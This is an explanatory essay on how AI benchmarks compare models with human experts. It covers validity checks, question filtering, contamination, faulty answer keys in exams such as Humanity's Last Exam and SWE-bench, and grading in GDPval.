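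Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, so about two thirds of these benchmarks could not by themselves support a claim about human-level performance.

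These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything since 2024. Still, only very large coding errors could turn 16% into a majority.

### Checking the label against the scores

Scores provide evidence of a benchmark's validity, in addition to the designer's arguments for it. Two tests of the same capability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different capabilities should agree less. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis after dropping those with saturated or unreliable scores.

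Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" failed the test, because a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two benchmarks with the same label did. The researchers also checked whether a model's answers on a pair of benchmarks were easier to predict from two separate ability scores than from one shared score. For a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, the second score raised AUROC by 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

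This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a model. Height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren of different ages because both depend on age, and larger, newer models may likewise be better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. Either way, the result complicates comparisons with people, because a model that has read far more than any person could beat people on a "reasoning" test through knowledge alone.

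Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal.

Individual benchmarks can also be mislabeled. In one item from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, so a higher BBQ score may reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

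### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many benchmark designers discard any question that current models can answer, although this filter has nothing to do with the definition of the capability. Humanity's Last Exam used such a filter. For its multiple-choice questions, models counted as failing if they did worse on average than random guessing. Phan and colleagues had a good reason to filter, since leading models scored over 90% on popular older tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between them. But filtering questions this way distorts comparisons between models and people.

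Suppose the developer writes 1,000 drug questions. The current model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 "familiar" questions and a 10% chance on each of 500 "awkward" ones. Pharmacists don't share the model's strengths and have a 50% chance on every question. The model and the pharmacists both average 50% over the whole set.

The developer now gives the model one attempt at each question and discards those it answers correctly. On average, 50 familiar and 450 awkward questions remain. If the same model takes this new test, it will answer on average 45 of the familiar questions and 45 of the awkward ones correctly, or 18% of the total. The pharmacists still get 50%. A year later, a new model is released that is no better on familiar questions but has a 40% chance of answering each awkward one correctly.

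| | All 1,000 questions | The 500 that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 50% | 50% |
| Model used for the filter | 50% | 18% |
| Later model | 65% | 45% |

The filter makes a model that performs as well as the pharmacists look far worse than them. It also exaggerates the later model's improvement, which is 27 points on the filtered set instead of 15 on the original, because awkward questions make up 90% of the filtered set but only half of the original. The later model still scores below the pharmacists on the filtered set, although it scores well above them on the original.

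The distortion arises because the model and the pharmacists find different questions hard. If pharmacists also had a 90% chance on the familiar questions and a 10% chance on the awkward ones, their score would fall to 18% along with the model's. Experts and models probably find some of the same questions hard on Humanity's Last Exam, but nobody can say how many without human scores on the filtered questions.

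The best score Phan and colleagues reported at launch was 13.4%, but they thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also warned against reading much into small changes in scores near zero, because some questions pass the filter only because a model happened to get them wrong. Questions with wrong reference answers also pass, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports 16 wrong or unphysical reference answers among 99 of the exam's physics questions.

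Filtering tasks by one model's results also affects models unequally. *FrontierScience* (2026), a set of expert-level science questions, left out some tasks that OpenAI's internal models had solved, and says this probably biases the results against those models relative to others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) measured the effect on legal multiple-choice questions. To get items that a model couldn't answer from the options alone, the study hid the question and filtered the items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4%. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, still answered 51.5% of the remaining items correctly without seeing the question, because the filter had left many clues that a better model could use.

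Some benchmarks that compare models with experts also select questions that a model answers poorly. *EuroExec* (2026), which reports in its full title that frontier models "fall short of expert judgment" on executive decisions, accepted a question only if Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the question's checklist on average over five attempts. The filter may therefore explain some of the shortfall, though probably less for models that differ a lot from Haiku. A designer who wants hard questions and a fair comparison could keep a random sample of the unfiltered questions and test both people and models on it.

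### Contamination and held-out sets

*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark items, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat. The Sally-Anne test is an obvious example, because a model's training data probably includes the story, the answer and several explanations of it.

The usual protection is a *held-out set* of questions that the designer keeps private. Suppose the developer splits 200 drug questions at random, publishes 100 and keeps the rest private. If a model scores 90% on the published half and 70% on the private half, the gap is more than three times its standard error of about 5.5 points, and contamination is a likely explanation. The random split matters because otherwise the private questions might be harder. Phan and colleagues keep a private set for this purpose, and *FrontierScience* published 160 of its more than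 700 questions and held back the rest. Bean and colleagues also recommend adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that makes it easier to detect a benchmark in training data.

Held-out items protect against memorised answers but not against heavy practice on the same kind of question. The history of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows this. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the foundation scores models on private puzzles.

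Models receive the grids as numbers, with each number standing for a colour. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's coding. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) conclude that ARC data must be well represented in the model. They could not tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, or how much it had helped.

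The colours are good evidence that the model had seen the benchmark's public material. They don't show that it had seen any private puzzles, but it may not have needed to. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, for millions of puzzles if necessary. If the private puzzles closely resemble the public ones, little in them will be new to a model trained this way.

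Whether such practice is unfair depends on the definition of the capability. A model that has worked through a million drug questions and then answers new ones correctly has learned about drugs, much as a pharmacist does. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system handles problems it was not prepared for, so practice on a million similar puzzles undermines the measurement.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay unfamiliar

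The foundation rebuilt the third version around this problem. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some things pursue goals. Designers may not use letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

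Every game had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Each game also had to combine several mechanisms, so that designers couldn't make later levels harder just by making them bigger. Except in the easy opening levels, random play was allowed to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries.

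The foundation also shifted from mostly public tasks to mostly private ones. It puts the ratio in ARC-AGI-2 at roughly ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other half are for a competition under tighter control. The foundation deliberately made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanisms.

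In an early experiment, the foundation hired researchers to build a harness (the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes a test) around a few public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation therefore never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

Because the private games are deliberately harder, a lower score on them is not evidence of contamination the way it would be after a random split. The foundation also accepted only games that at least two of ten people had solved completely, which favours people just as the filters above work against models.

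### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to comparing a model working alone with a person working alone. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks reward, so such tests push AI towards replacing workers, which would likely lower wages and increase inequality. The tests also do not score a model on whether it asks useful questions or admits doubt in a way that helps a colleague. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues, who found that maximising a model's accuracy on its own can make the team of person and model less effective. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how much better people do with AI than without it.

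The paper supports its argument about incentives with economic reasoning rather than measurements of how benchmarks have affected development. Bean and colleagues' review also suggests that benchmarks compare models directly with people less often than Kulveit and colleagues imply, since only a third of the benchmarks reviewed had a human baseline. But most of the benchmarks tested the model alone, so the complaint about neglected skills still holds.

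Testing a model alone and testing people who work with it measure different things, as Kulveit and colleagues accept. Suppose model X scores 80% on the drug test and model Y scores 75%. Pharmacists average 85% when they work with X, because its confident explanations hide its mistakes, and 92% with Y, which tells them when it is unsure. A hospital should choose Y to assist its pharmacists, but X is the better of the two for answering questions overnight with nobody checking. The 92% doesn't show that Y alone is as good as a pharmacist, and neither model's solo score predicts how well pharmacists will score when they work with it.

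Kulveit and colleagues propose quick solo tests for screening, simulated human partners during development, and real participants before deployment. The first study they sketch would use real bugs from open-source software and compare four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. The first two conditions are a human baseline and an ordinary benchmark run, so the study would also show how the model compares with people. METR's 2025 trial compared programmers working with and without AI but did not test the AI alone. A study of human-AI teams also has to measure how experienced participants are at working with AI, because otherwise a poor result could reflect either the model or their lack of practice.

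## Writing the answer key and having experts check it

Once the developer has chosen the drug questions, the people who wrote them usually supply the answers. A pharmacist writing an item may rely on guidance that has since changed, overlook a second way to read her own question, or mark option B when she meant C. She is also less likely than others to notice these mistakes, because she will read the question the way she meant it every time. Other people therefore have to check her work. They can solve the question themselves, or they can read her solution and decide whether it looks right. Reading her solution is quicker but misses more errors.

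### GPQA and the second expert

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, is the usual example of careful checking. The name is short for "Graduate-level Google-Proof Q&A", where "Google-proof" means that a web search should not be enough to find the answer.

An expert wrote each question. A second expert in the same field answered and criticised it, and the writer revised it in response. Another expert then answered the revised version. Finally, skilled people from outside the field tried the question with full access to the web.

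The second expert had to commit to an answer, so an ambiguous question or a wrong key was likely to show up as a disagreement. The expert who checked the revised question had not helped shape it and could test it afresh. The non-experts tested the difficulty. If they could find the answers online, the questions would measure search skill rather than knowledge of science.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a catalogue of benchmarks, reports 65% accuracy for the experts and 34% for the non-experts. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The gap is good evidence for the answer key, since experts would have no advantage if the answers had nothing to do with the science.

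But the experts disagreed with the key on about a third of the questions, and the 65% doesn't show whether they or the key was wrong. If the whole key was right, the experts were right 65% of the time. If one in ten of its answers was wrong and the experts never gave the same wrong answer, they were right on about 72% of the questions with a correct key answer (0.65/0.9). Someone has to review the disagreements to find out which is closer to the truth.

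Models have since overtaken both groups. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which covers a subset of 198 questions, with 95.45%, just ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on it because the scores have saturated. The top score corresponds to missing nine questions, and the key may be wrong on some of them.

That 95% is not directly comparable to the experts' 65%, which was measured on the wider set of questions. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because the expert checkers had answered them correctly, so people with the same training would presumably do better on Diamond than on GPQA as a whole.

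### Reviewers who did not have to solve the question

Humanity's Last Exam used a lighter check. Phan and colleagues asked each contributor for a question, an answer, a detailed solution, and their name and institution. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper.

Reviewers scored the questions that the models had failed to answer correctly and advised contributors on how to improve them. According to the instructions, the average review would take three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check whether the answer was plausible, but they did not have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes.

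One question in the exam asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A biologist can see within a minute that the question is clear and that the answer should be a small number. But she might have to find a paper on hummingbird anatomy or dissect a hummingbird to check whether the contributor's number is right.

The five-minute limit had a practical reason. If each question took two hours to solve, the roughly 13,000 that reached the reviewers would take 26,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. The organisers had to either find people to do that work or accept fewer questions. They chose to keep the questions and look for errors later.

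Testing the models first made the reviewers' job harder, because it raised the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have a wrong key. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, and removing those leaves 190. The models almost never give the same wrong answer as a faulty key, so nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain too. The reviewers now have about 240 questions, and about 21% of them have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the original submissions. This can happen without any cheating, because a contributor who is sincerely mistaken sees the models "fail" and concludes that the question is hard.

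After the exam's release, Phan and colleagues recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and settled disputes with the contributors. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, offered rewards to anyone who found a major error.

### The outside audit of 2025

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers in July 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions and used FutureHouse's agent, Crow, together with independent experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's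 *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

An answer that contradicts the literature isn't always wrong. Phan and colleagues deliberately accepted questions based on contributors' own experiments, and an outside reader may be unable to confirm those answers from published papers. They also say that the correct answer to some multiple-choice questions is the most plausible option, so an auditor who looks for a perfect answer may reject the key unfairly. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing that its agent could find mistakes that people had missed.

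Phan and colleagues ran their own checks in two rounds of 300 questions each. Experts reviewed the answers, and contributors could reply to objections. The team removed or revised questions after the first round, and the second gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions gave a rate of about 18%. That rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

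Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting an error. The stricter rule protects against a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant paper, and Phan and colleagues report several cases where one reviewer knew of a crucial source that the others had missed. But it also gives a say to the question's writer, who knows the subject best and has the most reason to defend the answer. Even the lowest of these figures is large for an exam on which the best model scored 13.4% at launch. With about 15% of the keys in doubt, a model could in principle have earned that score entirely on questions whose answers experts dispute.

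### Repairing the exam

A team at Alibaba, the company that develops the Qwen models, went through all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. The work had two stages.

In the first stage, outside experts judged whether each question was clear, its answer was correct and its written solution was sound. Several models also attempted each question eight times. If they all failed, or agreed on an answer that differed from the key, the question deserved a closer look. Experts inside the team, not the models, then made the decision, and they passed 668 questions without changes.

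The second stage dealt with questions that seemed faulty but repairable. Two independent groups of experts each proposed corrections that did not change what the question was meant to test. Models suggested further corrections and checked them for consistency, and the internal experts chose or combined corrections to produce the final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The team could not settle the other 689 and published them with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

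The repairs covered almost three quarters of the exam, but not all of them corrected wrong answers. Many changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect the score, and others fixed garbled notation in the question. In computer science, formatting problems made up 94.6% of the faults the team found in question texts.

But some of the answers were plainly wrong. One question was about where the damage was in a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The answer in the original key was the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nucleus of that nerve.

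The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts at each question. The last two columns cover only the questions where the team had changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
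| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The paper's text gives slightly different gains for several models, by up to about 1 percentage point. The order of the models on the whole exam hardly changes, but some of the gaps between them do. GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 3 Pro by 7 points on the original exam and by 5 on the repaired one.

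The table also allows a rough estimate of how many text-only questions needed a repair that could affect the score. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the exam (9.95/38.0). The same calculation gives the same figure for most of the other models. This estimate is higher than Phan and colleagues' 15.4%, but it includes repairs to wording and notation as well as to wrong answers.

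The repairs may have moved the key towards the models' answers, since models helped to propose them. A wrong answer shared by several models could have looked like a correction. Human experts had the final say at every step, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A team of experts with no access to model answers would be a better test. Qwen3-Max, which belongs to the team's own employer, gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it.

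The repairs also made the models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Some of the confident answers counted as mistakes on the original exam were evidently correct, and the answer key was wrong.

### Tests as an answer key

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so programming benchmarks usually use automatic tests as the answer key instead of a list of answers. A program counts as correct if it passes the tests, but the tests can reject a program that works or accept one that doesn't.

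SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from SWE-bench, which took them from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. In each case, a user reported a fault, and a programmer fixed it and added tests. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its repair has to pass the tests that failed because of the fault, along with older tests that check that everything else still works.

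The programmer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, not every possible fix, and OpenAI found many of the tasks unfair when it examined them. In 2024, it had experienced software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers independently assessing each one. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified, and for more than a year developers reported their models' scores on it as a standard measure of programming ability.

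This check was thorough by the standards of most benchmarks, but it still missed a great deal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February, of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

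The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that only accepted a particular way of writing the program. In one task, the tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the bug report, so a programmer who solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered work that the description had left out. One such task came from a fix for three separate bugs, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

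The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The audit was therefore more likely to find tests that are too strict, which tend to make a model fail, than tests that are too lenient, which accept incorrect fixes and would mostly have been among the unaudited tasks.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. This matters for the answer key because a model that remembers the original fix can pass an unfair test. One task required the setting `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from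 the project's later history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the 500 in the test.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

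An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks using the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then ran the code and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

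This audit also looked for tests that were too lenient. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents. The agents may have been worse at noticing what a test fails to check, or the engineers may have been stricter.

OpenAI conducted both audits. The company helped to create SWE-bench Verified and competes on both benchmarks, so it gains if readers blame its models' failures on the tests. But it also published evidence that its own model had memorised tasks, and it retracted advice it had given only five months earlier. Epoch AI offers some outside support, as it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The specific examples are easy to check because the tasks and tests are public, but the percentages are harder to check because they rest on the judgement of engineers whom OpenAI chose and trained.

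### What a wrong key does to a score

If 10% of the answers in the drug test's key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 90%. A pharmacist who answers 85% of the questions correctly scores 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%, if she is equally accurate on the questions with wrong keys and never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

To allow for solvers who do repeat them, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the solver's true accuracy, and m the share of wrong keys whose answer the solver happens to give. Then

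score = (1 − e) × a + e × m.

Luck makes m slightly larger than zero. On a question with four options, the pharmacist is wrong 15% of the time, and when she is wrong she has perhaps a one-in-three chance of choosing the key's wrong answer. That makes m about 5% and adds only half a point to her score. A model can have a much larger m if it has memorised the key or learned from the same faulty textbook as the person who wrote the question.

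| Solver | True accuracy (a) | Wrong keys matched (m) | Score when 10% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect solver | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Pharmacist | 85% | 0% | 76.5% |
| Model that has memorised the key's errors | 80% | 100% | 82% |

The model gives fewer correct answers than the pharmacist but scores 5.5 points higher. Errors in the key therefore don't affect all solvers equally, and they can reverse the result when only one solver has seen the key. If both had an m of zero, the errors would shrink the gap between them by a tenth without changing their order.

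The formula also limits how high a solver can score without matching errors in the key. If 10% of the keys are wrong, that limit is 90%. A score of 93% requires an m of at least 30%, even for a solver who knows everything. A developer who sees a score above the limit should suspect memorised answers, lucky matches, or a mistaken estimate of how many keys are wrong.

On SWE-bench Pro, for example, the best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, which accept incomplete work, can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. The model must have passed at least about 36 tasks with some other main fault, such as a test for something the instructions never mention. It may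 have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code or remembered the original solution, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

For SWE-bench Verified, the same reasoning gives a limit of 83.6% if the 82 faulty tasks are impossible without inside knowledge. The best score at the time of the February audit was 80.9%, and progress had slowed to 6 points in six months. The benchmark was running out of tasks that a model could fairly solve, so the slowdown did not necessarily mean that the models were reaching their limits.

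### Finding the errors before the models do

Our developer can catch many errors in the answer key by having a second pharmacist answer every question without seeing the key. If she sees it first, she may be swayed to agree with it. Suppose 5 of the key's 100 answers are wrong, and she is right 80% of the time. She will disagree with about 19 of the 95 correct answers and nearly all of the 5 wrong ones. Only about one in five of these 24 or so disagreements will be a real error in the key.

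The developer could also have a third pharmacist answer the questions blind, and review only those where both blind answers differ from the key. If the pharmacists' mistakes are independent, about 4 sound questions will remain alongside the 5 faulty ones, which is few enough to examine properly. But the mistakes won't be quite independent, because pharmacists learn from similar books, so more sound questions will remain and the check will miss any error the whole profession shares.

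Written reasons make that examination much faster. If the author has noted which guideline she used and how it applies to this patient, a colleague can see at once that the guideline has changed. The second pharmacist should write down her reasons too, so that they can dispute a particular step rather than whose word counts for more. But reasons help only if someone reads them. Every question in Humanity's Last Exam came with a detailed solution, yet among the questions that did not pass the first stage of *HLE-Verified*, more solutions were invalid than valid.

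An adjudicator who neither wrote nor answered the question is then a better choice than its author to make the final decision. The author should still be able to reply, since she may know a source that the others don't. The adjudicator also needs the option of leaving a question unresolved. *HLE-Verified* argues that keeping a faulty question does more harm than losing a sound one, because a faulty question distorts the scores, while losing a sound one only makes the test smaller.

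That is mostly right, but dropping questions can also distort the scores. Among the questions that failed the team's first stage, about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities were uncertain, whereas in mathematics most were either right or wrong. Removing the uncertain questions therefore leaves an exam with relatively more mathematics, which favours models that are good at it. The developer should compare the mix of subjects before and after the removal, and replace the missing questions.

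Even careful checkers miss errors, so the answer key is worth rechecking after the first models have been tested. The obvious place to start is with questions that several strong models get wrong, especially if the models give the same answer and it differs from the key. This takes little extra work, and *HLE-Verified* and both of OpenAI's audits worked partly this way.

Reviewing only the failures creates a bias, though. Say 10 of the 100 answers in the key are wrong and a model has matched 3 of them. Its failures lead the developer to the other 7, and each correction may raise the model's score. The 3 errors that counted in the model's favor remain uncorrected. To find those, the developer also has to check a random sample of the questions that the model got "right".

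The pharmacists' answers then need marking again with the corrected key. Otherwise the model's score is based on the corrected key and the pharmacists' scores on the faulty one, and part of the difference between them comes from the corrections.

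## Grading work that has no single right answer

The developer can use a corrected answer key to mark drug questions that have fixed answers, but not a letter explaining a drug interaction to a worried patient, because two excellent letters may have hardly a sentence in common. The same goes for reports, designs and most advice. Somebody has to read the finished work and judge it, and those judgements become the ground truth.

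### How GDPval compares a model with a professional

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests models on work that professionals do for a living, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy in which people work mostly on a computer. They recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten.

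Each professional wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished piece of work that answers it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains that the finished work is either a real product or something similar that the professional made for the benchmark. Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the task with the files supplied. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

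Other experts from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and gave their reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. The experts rated 47.6% of its work as good as the professional's or better. (The paper's next sentence describes this as "just over half the tasks", which doesn't match its own figure.)

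The comparison was not fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the filenames but left the work itself unchanged, and they warn that graders may have recognized the models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognized AI work might have marked it up or down depending on their attitude to AI. One could measure the effect by asking graders to guess which work came from a model, then comparing the verdicts of those who guessed correctly with those of the rest.

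The verdicts also reflect both appearance and substance. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt that mostly told it to check its formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Graders are right to count layout, since clients care about it too, but a model can evidently close part of the gap with professionals without getting better at the underlying work.

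A win rate also doesn't show how much worse the losing work was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work in cases where it had lost to the professional's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse, including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a label for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

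### What a tie is worth

The 47.6% figure counts ties as successes for the model. Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and in 100 comparisons the graders prefer the model's work 40 times, prefer the professional's 40 times and call 20 ties. Each then wins or ties 60% of the time. Parity on this measure is therefore 50% plus half the share of ties, though it would be exactly 50% if each tie counted as half a win. Claude Opus 4.1 was still behind, because the experts preferred the professional's work in the remaining 52.4% of comparisons.

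The uncertainty is larger than it would be with 1,980 independent verdicts, because the nine verdicts on each task are not independent of one another. If the 220 tasks are a random sample, the standard error could be as large as √(0.476 × 0.524 / 220), or 3.4 percentage points.

### Later scores

By December 2025 the best result was much higher. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a 70.9% win rate for GPT-5.2 against industry professionals. If this figure includes ties, the professionals won 29.1% of the time, so GPT-5.2 won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than 41.8 of the 70.9 points. That would put GPT-5.2 ahead of the professionals on these tasks if human experts did the grading, as they had at launch.

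More recent results mostly compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks, but it turns blind comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A high rating shows that a model does better than other models, not how it would compare with an accountant. OpenAI now has an internal successor, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on GDPval v2, but it doesn't name the graders or give a score against professionals, so readers can't tell whether the model does better or worse than professionals.

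A high score on GDPval also doesn't carry over to all paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Like GDPval, it counts the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. Human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety grade the work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports a best result of 2.5% when the index launched and 16.1%, by Claude Fable 5, about eight months later. Scores are probably lower than on GDPval partly because the projects often require specialised design software. GDPval also gives the model the full context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

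### When graders disagree

If two pharmacists grade the same 100 letters as "pass" or "fail" and agree on 80, their agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it would happen by chance. If each passed 70 letters chosen at random, both would pass a letter 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of the letters without reading any.

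*Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining agreement the graders achieved. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same 80% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If each pharmacist passes 90 of the 100 letters and they agree on 80, then each fails ten letters and no letter is failed by both. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is about −0.11.

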